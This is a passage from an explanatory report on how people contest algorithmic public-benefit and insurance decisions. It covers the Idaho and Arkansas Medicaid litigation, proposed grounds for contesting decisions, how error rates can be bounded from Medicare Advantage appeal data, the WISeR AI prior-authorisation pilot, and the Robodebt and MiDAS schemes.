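| Reviewer | The person has evidence of an error but nowhere to take it | Evidence without forum |
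| Standard | The person has to guess what would persuade the reviewer | Forum without standards |
| Remedy | The agency accepts the challenge but corrects nothing | Standards without remedies |

Stewart argues that regulation and research focus on opacity and neglect access to evidence. In 168 legal disputes over algorithms, people with at least some access to evidence about the system won 101 of the 109 cases that had ended. Those without access won one of 11. Good explanations made little difference. In four cases the organisation explained its decision in detail but gave no access to evidence, and all four challenges failed.

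The size of the gap doesn't show how many more people would win if agencies opened their records. Lawyers avoid cases they cannot prove, and Stewart acknowledges that plaintiffs with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. Stewart also classified all the cases alone and counted borderline cases as having partial access if the plaintiffs could make a specific, testable claim about the system. Plaintiffs who can do that already have a better case, so the coding adds to the problem.

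### A budget appeal in Idaho

Idaho's programme pays for adults with developmental disabilities to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. An assessor interviews the person and someone who knows them, then enters the answers in a form. Software starts from a fixed sum and adds or subtracts money for each answer. For one woman in 2011, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, before further adjustments. The person then has to plan a year of care within the resulting budget.

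According to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a state argued that calculating a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property or give them a right to a hearing. A federal appeals court disagreed and upheld an order that stopped the state from reducing budgets without proper notice. If the court had accepted the argument, an agency could have avoided appeals by calling its decision a calculation.

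The notices were the longest-running problem. A federal trial court rejected the first version in its *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2012) and a second version later. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the US District Court for the District of Idaho rejected a third. On that form, an assessor could tick a box saying she had "verified" a change without explaining how. If someone's budget fell because another person had said he was better at dressing himself, he would not know what to dispute.

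Even a participant who understood the reasons could not prove them wrong. The assessor scored abilities and behaviour in a booklet of about 20 pages, then copied the scores by hand to three worksheets. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could see parts of the booklet but not copy it or use it at a hearing, because its publisher feared losing sales and wanted the questions kept confidential. The court found that the risk of error outweighed these concerns, which the state could address by disclosing only the necessary pages under a protective order.

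One of two programme managers first reviewed the file and could raise the budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Neither the law nor the state's regulations defined that phrase, which left the managers too much discretion, and they did not give reasons when they refused. The hearing officer who could review the case later had too little authority. They could uphold a decision on the care plan or send it back, but could not change a budget or approve a rejected service.

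An appeal was also too difficult for most participants. A service coordinator testified that hearings alone took two to four hours and that none of her clients could prepare a case without a lot of help. In 2009, the state had stopped paying coordinators to advocate for participants. By March 2015, 859 participants had no guardian and did not live with a close relative. A programme manager could not name anything the state did to make sure these participants' appeals were filed.

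The court decided which safeguards were necessary by weighing what the person stood to lose, how much a safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost the state. The risk of error was high. The state began building the formula with 3,512 records, but its software could use only 733. (The court wrote that 66 per cent went unused, but its own counts give 79 per cent.) The state's staff estimated that the formula gave 10 to 15 per cent of people too little, but they had never checked.

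The court gave the state 90 days to produce four plans:

1. Let participants see the parts of the booklet they need and use them in an appeal.
2. Find a competent person to help each participant before confirming a budget cut.
3. Define "health and safety" and list the documents that would prove it.
4. Improve the formula and test it regularly.

None of the plans let hearing officers change a budget. The requirement to find a helper is the most unusual one and has no equivalent in Stewart's taxonomy. It may have been the most valuable requirement for people who could not read the notice.

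A settlement later included a written standard, better notices and copies of the scoring booklet, according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. However, ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the state still had no fair new system in 2024, when the court appointed a special master to speed up the work. The ACLU represented the participants, so "fair" is one side's description, but the appointment shows that the remedy has been slow.

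### Winning an appeal in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their professional judgement to decide how much help older and disabled people received at home. The state then adopted an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs). Almost half of the people in the programme lost services after the change, according to the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022).

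The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* describes how an assessment in February 2016 cut Bradley Ledgerwood's care to 32 hours a week and Ethel Jacobs's to 35. Both appealed, which put the cuts on hold, and they also sued together in federal court. In June a hearing officer overturned Ledgerwood's cut because the state had not explained it adequately. Because his hours were restored, he was no longer part of the lawsuit. Jacobs's son withdrew her appeal so that the suit could continue. An agency can therefore keep a faulty rule out of court by reversing the decision for each person who contests it.

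The federal court had declined in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016) to stop the state from using its assessment tool. After a trial in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, Jacobs won part of her case in *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016). She won her claim about notice, and the state had to explain cuts in plain terms, refer to the method and be as specific as practicable about the person's health. She lost her claim that the state had no clear standards, although a similar claim had succeeded in Idaho. The judge gave the reasons orally, so the written judgment does not explain why the outcomes differed.

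A right to reasons is valuable, but an agency can comply by explaining the same cut more clearly. In January 2017 Ledgerwood and six others therefore challenged the rule itself in a state court, alleging that the algorithm had cut their hours of care by an average of 43 per cent. The court issued a temporary order protecting their care, which the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. The Supreme Court also held that they did not have to finish their individual appeals first.

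In May 2018 the trial court barred the state from using RUGs for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. The Arkansas Department of Human Services explains that its original public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change. The court did not find that the algorithm was inaccurate. The state responded with an emergency rule that used the same method, and the trial court held the state in contempt. The Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding because the state had adopted the emergency rule lawfully, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019).

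The state could not go back to relying on nurses either, because a federal official had told it that the government would not approve a method based on professional discretion, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Legislators cleared new rules for the algorithm, although the chairman of their subcommittee said it was "not the system we want", according to the newspaper. In January 2019 the state began using another assessment tool, which also ran people's answers through an algorithm.

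The new tool led to the lawsuit *Elder v. Gillespie*. Medicaid rules require the state to give at least ten days' notice of a cut and to continue the person's care if they appeal in time. Ginger Elder and two other people asked for their care to continue, but the state ended or reduced it anyway. Elder went without services for about two months and the others for about three. The state called this a mistake and restored their care after they sued or their lawyer intervened. They alleged that the same thing had happened to at least 30 people, and that the state's computers made cuts automatically within ten days. The appeals court allowed the case to proceed, but no court had yet tested those allegations.

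It can be easier to sue over a decision that is made repeatedly. State officials are generally immune from federal lawsuits over past wrongs, but the appeals court let Elder's case continue partly because the next annual assessment could cause the same harm. In 2025 the same court rejected a Nebraska woman's claim over a notice that had ended her Medicaid coverage, because she had not alleged a continuing violation, according to ElderLawAnswers' *State Medicaid Officials Immune from Federal Claim*. Someone who has lost a benefit entirely may therefore find it harder to sue in that court than someone who still faces yearly cuts.

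### Three grounds for a challenge

People contesting a decision need an argument as well as a procedure that gives them a hearing. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) propose three grounds on which an organisation should, by its own standards, change a decision. Their examples are mostly loans and exams, but the grounds also apply to care.

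One ground for contesting a decision is that equally accurate models disagree about the person. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as its random starting point, and these can change the result for an individual without changing the model's overall accuracy. Suppose an agency gives extra home care to people whom a model predicts are likely to need a nursing home. It trains 100 equally accurate models, and a certain man would qualify for the care under 40 of them but not under the other 60. If he should get the care, 60 models are wrong, and if he should not, 40 are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40 per cent chance of being wrong about him.

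This shows that the refusal has weak support, but not that he should get the care. It is a better reason to have a person examine the case than to reverse the decision automatically. Someone also has to train the other models. Freiesleben and colleagues want them drawn at random, without regard to the person's details, so that neither side can select models that favour it.

Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices* describes a similar case, in which the state's software and the founder of the RUGs system reached different results for the same client. Legal Aid represented people who had lost care, but if its account is right, at least one of the results was wrong, because two calculations under the same rules should agree. That gave the client a stronger argument than a disagreement between models would.

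A person can also contest a decision because the data are wrong. Idaho's form had four levels of help with using the toilet, from "independent" to "total support", and each produced a different sum. If an assessor chose "supervision" for a man who needed total support, he could prove the mistake with a carer's statement and ask the state to recalculate. The agency would find it hard to refuse, because it would have to argue that its own formula produces the wrong budget from correct answers. The man needs to see the recorded answers to find the mistake, and Freiesleben and colleagues also want people to be able to test what the model would do with corrected ones.

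The last ground for contesting a decision is that it left out evidence that should have changed it. If Australia's aged-care tool has assessed someone with motor neurone disease, the missing evidence could be a neurologist's opinion on how soon she will need a wheelchair. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, on average, more information never increases errors if the decision-maker uses it perfectly. Reviewers don't use it perfectly, as shown by the bail judges who made decisions worse by overriding a risk score. A reviewer should therefore ask for a specific fact and an explanation of how it changes the person's needs. This puts a heavy burden on the person, because no model can calculate the effect of the missing fact.

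None of the three grounds lets a person challenge the agency's aim. Someone who thinks home care should support a full life, not just "health and safety", objects to that aim, and correcting the data won't resolve the objection.

### The limits of "you would have been approved if..."

A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. It is easy to produce and understand. It can also expose discrimination, for example by showing that a person would have been approved if they had been of another race and nothing else had changed.

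Huang and Grote argue that such explanations are much less useful for finding other errors. Many of them are true at once, and an agency can choose one that doesn't help the person. "You would have received more hours if you lived alone" may be correct, but it does not reveal that the assessor entered the wrong answer about eating. Showing people their recorded answers would be a simpler way to find such mistakes. Checking every combination of suspect characteristics is rarely practical, because three characteristics have seven combinations and ten have 1,023.

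People may also need expert knowledge to recognise which explanation is useful. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have made this prediction if he were not vegan. The prediction looks reasonable because vegan diets often contain less iron, but the man has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. The explanation helps him only if he knows how diet, iron and his illness are related.

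Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a person can show that a model is wrong about someone without showing that it is wrong about them. Suppose a woman learns that she would have received ten more hours if she were 71 instead of 70. She may be right that one year should not matter so much, but the model may be giving too many hours to people of 71 and the right number to her.

Huang and Grote would let people ask a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker who knows the system. Stewart proposes a similar but more detailed scheme. A person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the model that made the decision, and could then try up to 50 changes. If a change that should not matter reversed the result, or moved the person by more than 15 percentile points, the organisation would have to justify the difference. The numbers are provisional, and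 Stewart has not tested the scheme with people appealing decisions.

The limit on questions is meant to protect private data and stop people from reconstructing the model. It makes less sense for a public formula like Idaho's. Under a partial settlement that the court provisionally approved in 2016, anyone could inspect and copy the state's budget methods, so a case worker with a spreadsheet could test as many answers as needed.

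### When one decision follows another

Appeals usually concern one decision, but a sequential policy can do harm through many small ones. Suppose a policy reduces a woman's 20 weekly hours of care by 3 per cent at each of ten reviews. No cut is larger than 36 minutes, but she ends up with about 14 hours and 45 minutes. By the time she notices, the deadlines for appealing most of the cuts have passed. A notice should therefore show the total change over a longer period, and a person should be able to challenge the whole series when the latest cut arrives.

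People rarely receive notice when a policy withholds an action. An outreach programme like SAHELI could send each mother an occasional summary, such as "we considered you in 26 weeks and called you in none", with a way to report facts the programme does not have. To do this, it would need to record the weeks in which it did not call her.

Some learned policies also choose certain actions at random to find out what works. If each of 10,000 women in a programme had a 10 per cent chance of a call every week, about 650 of them (0.9²⁶, or 6.5 per cent) would get no call in 26 weeks by chance alone. A woman who appeals needs to know what her chance was, whether it was the right chance for someone in her position, and whether the programme was entitled to randomise that action. The agency should record the probability as well as the result. A test version of the model should also report probabilities,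 because a random policy can choose different actions for the same inputs.

When calls are limited, a successful appeal takes a call from another woman, who has no part in the appeal and may never hear of it. A programme with 300 calls a week could reserve 15 for corrections and give any unused ones to the next women on the list. Some women would still not get a call, but reviewers could correct a mistake about one woman without taking away a call already assigned to another.

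The hardest problem is that the person's situation changes before the remedy arrives. Elder's lawyers argued in *Elder v. Gillespie et al* (2021), before the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, that restoring her care did not make up for the care and treatment she had missed. The new situation can also distort the next decision. Suppose a wrongful cut forces a man's daughter to give up her job and look after him. A tool that factors in how well his needs are already met, as Australia's does, may then rate him as needing less paid care. Correcting the original mistake and rerunning the tool would not help him, because the mistake has changed his situation, so the reviewer should assess him as if the cut had not happened.

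Continuing care during an appeal avoids much of this, which is why Medicaid's rule matters so much.

### Counterfactual action sequences

To repair the effects of a past decision, a reviewer has to estimate what would have happened without it. A *counterfactual action sequence* is a technical aid for this. Software takes the actions that a person actually received and searches for a similar series that would probably have led to a better outcome. It works as follows:

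1. The software starts with the record of the person's states, the actions taken and the outcome.
2. It uses a causal model of how actions change states, usually estimated from other people's records.
3. It infers which chance events are consistent with what happened to this person, such as an infection in the second month, and keeps them the same.
4. It changes a limited number of actions, recalculates the later states, and reports the series with the best expected outcome.

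Limiting how many decisions can change keeps the result close to the real case and easy to examine. If a sepsis policy made 12 decisions with 25 possible doses each, there are 288 ways to change one decision and 38,304 ways to change one or two. If changing only the fourth dose would probably have saved the patient, a reviewer can start by examining that decision.

The method assumes that the state includes everything that affected both the choice of action and the outcome. Otherwise the model may represent a large dose as the cause of the illness that prompted it. The method also assumes that the causal model is right about individuals, which data alone cannot establish.

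Suppose that 30 per cent of people like a certain woman go to hospital if they receive 12 hours of care a week, and 10 per cent do if they receive 20. She received 12 hours and went to hospital. If extra care never causes an admission, there is a two-thirds chance that 20 hours would have kept her out of hospital, because only a third of the people who go to hospital with 12 hours would also go with 20. But if extra care prevents some admissions and causes others, for instance because a carer notices symptoms and calls an ambulance, the chance could be anywhere from two thirds to 100 per cent. Even a perfect trial comparing 12 and 20 hours could not narrow that range. Over ten decisions, the uncertainty can become much larger.

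A counterfactual sequence of actions with a better outcome does not prove that the policy made a mistake, because it is identified in hindsight and the policy had to act on what was known at the time. A dose that was reasonable on Monday may look wrong on Friday because the patient developed an infection nobody could have predicted. Counterfactual sequences are therefore better grounds for starting a review than for overturning a decision. The reviewer should check whether the action was reasonable given the information available when the policy chose it.

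## What appeal records show

A successful appeal corrects one decision, and records of many appeals might show how often a system is wrong. But these records are easy to misread because most people who are refused something never appeal. The largest set of figures comes from Medicare Advantage. These private plans cover about 33 million people in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities. The plans require *prior authorisation* for many services, meaning a doctor has to ask the insurer to approve the treatment in advance.

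### Denials in Medicare Advantage

In 2024, the latest year with complete figures, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in full or in part, or 7.7 per cent of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis of government data by the health-research organisation KFF. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the appealed denials. Between 2019 and 2024, the appeal rate rose from 7.5 per cent to 11.5 per cent, while the overturn rate stayed above 80 per cent.

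KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 per cent of non-urgent requests and reversed 67 per cent of the denials that people appealed. These newer figures are incomplete because insurers did not have to publish how many people appealed.

The fall in the overturn rate from 81 per cent in 2024 to 67 per cent in 2025 may not be real. The 2024 figure pools all appeals, so an insurer with few appeals hardly affects it. For 2025, KFF had only percentages and weighted them by each insurer's membership. Kaiser Permanente therefore counts for much more in the 2025 average, because its members appealed only 1.6 per cent of denials in 2024. It reversed only 40 per cent of the denials that were appealed, which lowers that average.

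Both sets of figures cover all denials, whether or not software played a part. A bill in Congress would make plans report how many requests they approved or denied with technology such as AI. Without that information, nobody can use these records to tell whether automated denials are wrong more often than other denials.

### From overturn rate to error rate

As with Australia's aged-care reviews, the overturn rate is not the error rate, because it covers only the decisions that people challenged. Let q be the share of denials that people appeal, r the share of those that reviewers overturn, and u the share of the *unappealed* denials that were wrong. If the appeal rulings are right, then

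share of denials that were wrong = qr + (1 − q)u

Nobody has examined the unappealed denials, so the share of them that were wrong, u, could be anything from 0 to 1. If q is the share of denials appealed and r is the share of those appeals that succeeded, the true share of denials that were wrong lies between qr and qr + (1 − q). For 2024, the lower limit is 0.115 × 0.807, or 9.3 per cent, and the upper limit is 9.3 + 88.5, or 97.8 per cent. Insurers therefore wrongly denied between 380,000 and 4 million requests that year.

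The width of this range is 1 − q, so it depends only on how many people appeal. A higher overturn rate moves the range up a little without narrowing it. Comparing overturn rates can also be misleading, as KFF's figures for 2022 show. Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, requires prior authorisation for a short list of services.

| Denials | Appealed | Overturned | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
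|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Kaiser Permanente, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Traditional Medicare, medical equipment, 2022 | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% | 99.5% |
| Traditional Medicare, ambulance trips, 2022 | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% | 85.6% |

Appeals about medical equipment succeeded more than twice as often as appeals about ambulance trips. But five of every hundred ambulance denials were overturned on appeal, compared with one of every hundred equipment denials. These figures don't show which service had the higher error rate.

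The same caution applies to the most striking recent figure, which comes from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests to move patients into skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after an illness or injury. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12 per cent of these requests. Patients and doctors appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the denials that were appealed. The overturn rate was 97 per cent for denials by naviHealth, a contractor owned by UnitedHealth Group that handled half of all the requests.

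These results put the share of wrong denials between 17 and 99 per cent. Even at the lower limit, one denial in six kept a patient from care that the insurer later accepted was due. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports lower overturn rates, of 36 per cent for long-term care hospitals and 43 per cent for inpatient rehabilitation. These rates could be lower because reviewers are stricter or because patients with good cases appeal less often, so they don't show that insurers judge those requests better.

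### Narrowing the range

One reasonable assumption is that unappealed denials are wrong no more often than appealed ones, because doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. If so, u cannot exceed r, and the upper limit for 2024 falls from 97.8 to 80.7 per cent. The assumption fails if the people with the strongest cases are the least able to appeal. In the nursing-facility data, insurers denied 40 per cent of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes and 11 per cent of requests from everyone else. Many nursing-home residents are frail or have dementia, so a low appeal rate among them would be weak evidence that the denials were right.

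A change in the appeal rate can further narrow the range of possible error rates. Suppose an insurer makes appealing easier and changes nothing else. Before the change, people appeal 10 of every 100 denials and win 8. Afterwards, they appeal 20 and win 12. The ten additional appeals produce four wins, a success rate of 40 per cent. If appeals against the other 80 denials would succeed no more often than those ten, at most 32 of the 80 are wrong, and the error rate lies between 12 and 44 per cent. Comparing different insurers would work much less well, because they differ in which services need approval and which doctors are exempt.

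The best evidence about unappealed denials comes from examining a random sample of all denials. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) reports an expert review of 250 prior-authorisation denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. It estimates that 13 per cent of denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Some insurers applied their own criteria, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others asked for more documents when the file already contained enough.

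In 2019 people appealed 7.5 per cent of denials and won more than 80 per cent of the time, so appeals exposed about 6 wrong denials in every 100. If 13 in every 100 were wrong, the other 7 were among the 92.5 that nobody appealed. That makes u, the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, about 8 per cent, roughly a tenth of the overturn rate. The figure is approximate because the sample and the appeals do not cover exactly the same insurers and period. It may also be out of date, because since 2024 a federal rule has required the plans to follow traditional Medicare's criteria, which should prevent some errors of the kind the reviewers found.

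The reviewers and the people deciding appeals may also have meant different things by "wrong". A doctor who appeals can send a document that was missing from the original request. The denial was then correct on the evidence the insurer had, even though the patient was entitled to the treatment. If 40 per cent of successful appeals in 2024 had depended on new documents, the lower limit for the share of denials that were wrong on the original file would fall from 9.3 to 5.6 per cent.

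Appeal rulings can also be wrong. The insurer itself decides the first appeal. In Medicare Advantage, an independent reviewer automatically examines any denial that the insurer upholds. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers review their own denials more carefully. In 2025, plans without such automatic review reversed 47 per cent of appealed denials in Medicaid and 43 per cent in the insurance marketplaces. Some of the gap with Medicare Advantage could be due to wrongly upheld denials, which the formula counts as correct.

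### Medicare's trial of AI in prior authorisation

In January 2026 traditional Medicare began a trial called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It introduced prior authorisation in six states for services that the government considers prone to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections in the spine and implanted nerve stimulators. In each state, a private company reviews requests with the help of AI. The programme affects about 6.4 million people and is due to run until the end of 2031, according to Think Global Health's *AI-Driven Pilot Program Delays Access to Care for Americans*.

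Little is known about the companies' software. An engineer at one of them told Think Global Health that it performs much like the text-analysis tools insurers have used for decades. The software assesses one request at a time and is not a sequential decision policy.

The *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, requires a suitably licensed clinician to confirm, for every refusal, that the request fails the coverage rules. This puts the human check where a mistake would hurt a patient and lets companies approve simple requests quickly. The check adds little protection if clinicians almost never disagree with the software.

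The available results vary widely between states.

| State and company | Reported decisions |
|---|---|
| Oklahoma, Humata Health | Approves 88% immediately; clinicians review the rest and approve many of them |
| Texas, Cohere Health | Approves 62% at first submission and 84% after physician review |
| Ohio, Innovaccer | Approves about 80%; dismisses about 22% of all cases without a decision |
| Washington, Virtix Health | Refused more than it approved in the first three months |

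The Texas figures in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* are the most informative about human review. Of every 38 requests that did not get immediate approval, 22 were approved after a physician looked at them, so physicians there are evidently not just signing refusals. If the software had marked all 38 for refusal, physicians would have disagreed with it more than half the time. But it may instead have sent physicians any request it could not approve with confidence, which would be a sensible use of deferral.

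Traditional Medicare already required prior authorisation for some services, and it approved about 77 per cent of those requests in 2024. This is a better comparison for the 84 per cent than the Medicare Advantage approval rate of above 92 per cent that critics use, because the government also chose many of those services for suspected overuse. Compared with the 77 per cent, the Texas rate looks unremarkable and the results in Washington stand out more.

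The Ohio figures, which Innovaccer presented with the Ohio State Medical Association (2026), cover 45,000 cases since May. The company dismissed almost 10,000 of them for reasons such as the service being outside the programme or the provider being ineligible. A dismissal counts as neither an approval nor a refusal, so if a doctor used the wrong code and gave up, the case would not appear in the approval or refusal rate.

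### Delays and missing letters

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records and published about 1,000 pages in September 2026. The records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. Companies are supposed to reply within 72 hours, but one request had been pending for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio described patients crying in pain while waiting for approval.

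Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher, used to drive two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection every quarter. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that Curry learned on one trip that he now needed approval, and had to make the journey again. Appeal records would not include him, since he eventually got the injection. In Washington, 16 hospitals reported that procedures that once took about two weeks to complete now took four to eight weeks just to get approved.

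The agency's letters to the companies show that missing or incomplete notices are another obstacle to appeals. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes a 6 February letter in which the agency told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for up to 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters. Virtix had sent some blank or incomplete letters, and the agency questioned its pattern of refusals.

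Genzeon accepted "full responsibility" and told the agency that it had resolved most causes of the backlog. Zyter blamed a late and hurried start and said that its technical faults had not affected clinical review. Innovaccer had warned the agency before the launch that its software was incomplete and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Humata's chief executive, Jeremy Friese, played down the delays and pointed to the 88 per cent of requests that his company approves immediately. Cohere referred questions to the agency.

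CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* promises timeliness, accuracy and transparency. The agency's letters show that it acted on complaints by demanding a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatening to withhold payment. As Hanson notes, the letters do not establish that anyone lost care they needed. They cover only the first three months, when the rushed launch may have caused some of the trouble.

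### Why WISeR appeals will be hard to interpret

A refusal under WISeR does not itself give anyone a right of appeal. According to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), a copy of Senate proceedings, a doctor can request approval from the company, request it through the regional contractor that pays Medicare's claims, or treat the patient without asking and have the company review the claim before payment. After a refusal, the doctor may resubmit the request any number of times. To appeal, the doctor must provide the treatment anyway and submit a claim. The ordinary appeals process becomes available only if the contractor denies that claim, as The National Law Review explains.

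Few doctors will implant a nerve stimulator after Medicare has signalled that it won't pay. Patients who go without treatment after a refusal will therefore be missing from the appeal figures, however strong their cases, so a low appeal rate won't show that patients and doctors accepted the refusals. The number of successful resubmissions would be more useful than the appeal rate, provided that the agency separates requests with new evidence from identical ones that a different reviewer approved.

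In June 2026, 31 House Democrats asked CMS for refusal rates, appeal rates and reversals in each state and complained that it had not released comprehensive data, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*. The figures that have emerged since then mostly cover refusals and delays, so nobody outside the pilot can yet calculate even a lower limit for wrong refusals.

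CMS pays the companies a share of the money that a refusal saves, unless a resubmission or an appeal overturns it. It also pays less to companies with poor scores for accuracy and speed, but EFF found that a low score reduces payments by only 5 to 10 per cent.

Suppose a company paid per refusal correctly refuses 800 requests and wrongly refuses 200, and its errors reduce every payment by 10 per cent. If nobody challenges the wrong refusals, it receives the equivalent of 900 full payments (1,000 × 0.9), compared with 800 if it had refused only the right ones. The wrong refusals stop being profitable only when doctors get more than 56 per cent of them reversed. On these figures, an appeal rate of a few per cent is not enough to deter the company from wrongly refusing requests. The calculation leaves out the cost of handling resubmissions, which the company has to bear, and the threat of losing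 the contract. Those may be stronger deterrents than the cut in payment.

Sources disagree about who makes the decisions. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for certain claims to the companies. The engineer who spoke to Think Global Health claimed that agency employees make the final determinations. A patient challenging a refusal needs to know which account is right.

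### Who appeals

Many people do not challenge a refusal. In a 2023 survey by the Commonwealth Fund, a US health foundation, 17 per cent of insured adults of working age reported that their insurer had refused to cover care that a doctor recommended. More than half of them said that neither they nor their doctor had challenged the refusal. This still suggests a much higher rate of challenge than in Medicare Advantage, where people appeal 11.5 per cent of denials, but the survey covered a younger group, and some respondents may have counted a phone call as a challenge.

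Whether anyone appeals also depends on who would have to file the appeal. KFF notes that Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and contracts with an affiliated group of doctors. Those doctors may settle disagreements informally or be reluctant to appeal against their own organisation. Either would help explain why 1.6 per cent of Kaiser's denials were appealed, compared with 19.9 per cent of CVS Health's. In traditional Medicare, the appeal rate for ambulance trips may be high because the rule covers patients who need repeated journeys, so one denial can cost the ambulance company a series of fares.

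Unequal appeals are easier to see in property tax because a home's official valuation can be checked against its sale price. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county had long valued cheaper homes at a higher fraction of their sale price than expensive ones, so owners of cheaper homes paid tax at a higher effective rate. The county replaced its old formulas and manual adjustments with a machine-learning model, which reached Chicago in 2021. The model's valuation of a home stays in force until the next reassessment.

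In Chicago the new model removed about half of the bias against cheaper homes. The valuation of a $200,000 home fell by 19 per cent relative to that of a home worth about $543,000. Liu illustrates this as a tax saving of about $660 a year. The average valuation error fell from 40 to 28 per cent. Fairness did not improve similarly in the northern or southern suburbs, where valuations were already more accurate or house prices had changed the pattern before the model was introduced.

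Chicago's gain remained after appeals. Liu's estimates were nearly identical when calculated with post-appeal valuations. Appeals could have undone the gain because they became more common as property values rose, and when the owner of an expensive home wins a lower valuation, other owners have to make up the lost tax.

The appeals themselves may still have been unfair, because Liu measured how much the bias changed when the new model came into use. Appeals that favoured expensive homes equally before and after would have shifted tax onto cheaper homes in both periods without affecting that change. The study is good evidence that correcting the valuations for everyone can help people who never appeal. An assessor who had relied on appeals to find mistakes would have looked mostly at expensive homes, even though the old system overvalued the cheap ones.

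### Robodebt and MiDAS

Two older welfare systems show that people can repeatedly win appeals against an error without the agency correcting it. Both systems used hand-written rules rather than learned policies.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran on a large scale from 2016 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and, when it had no better information, assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She truthfully reported no income while on benefits. Averaging spreads her pay over 26 fortnights at $1,000 each, so she seems to have hidden $13,000 of income while on benefits.

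From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging a person's income could not by itself prove a debt. Those rulings came from the tribunal's first tier, which did not publish its decisions or bind the department in other cases. The department could have challenged them at the second tier, where a loss would have been public, but it let them stand and went on averaging other people's incomes. The government did not concede that the method was unlawful until November 2019, in a case before the Federal Court. The following year it promised to refund about 470,000 debts.

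From October 2013, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of unemployment-benefit fraud. It could spread earnings evenly over weeks in which a person had not worked. It sent people a questionnaire and, if they did not reply, could automatically find them guilty of fraud, with a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefit. Many had stopped claiming and no longer checked the online account where the notices arrived, so they missed the appeal deadline. Some who did appeal won, but the automatic findings continued until 2015. The state later reviewed 22,427 findings made without human involvement and reversed 93 per cent.

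Real systems have had error rates near both ends of the range from 9 to 98 per cent. Reviews that did not depend on anyone appealing found error rates of 13 per cent in Medicare Advantage and 93 per cent in Michigan. In Australia's aged-care reviews, the department changed 59 per cent of the decisions it ruled on, a result that could come from a system with an error rate near either end.

Even if every appeal succeeds, the number of people with uncorrected decisions can keep growing. If a faulty rule wrongly affects 1,000 people a month, and 5 per cent of them appeal and win, after 32 months 1,600 people have had their decisions corrected and 30,400 have not. To correct the rest, an agency has to record why each appeal succeeded, look for other decisions with the same fault, and reopen them without waiting for the people affected to appeal.

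US regulators do not yet have detailed data on Medicare Advantage decisions. Insurers report totals without the type of service or the reason for the decision, so HHS OIG recommended that CMS regularly collect a record of every request, including the service and the contractor that handled it. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and had not carried out the recommendation by late 2026.

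## What the law requires

As of December 2026, the EU's main rules on human oversight of AI are law but do not apply yet. They are part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and most were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Older data-protection law still applies, and the UK, Canada and the United States have their own rules. Hardly any of these laws give affected people a say over what a policy optimises.

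### What applies in the EU, and when

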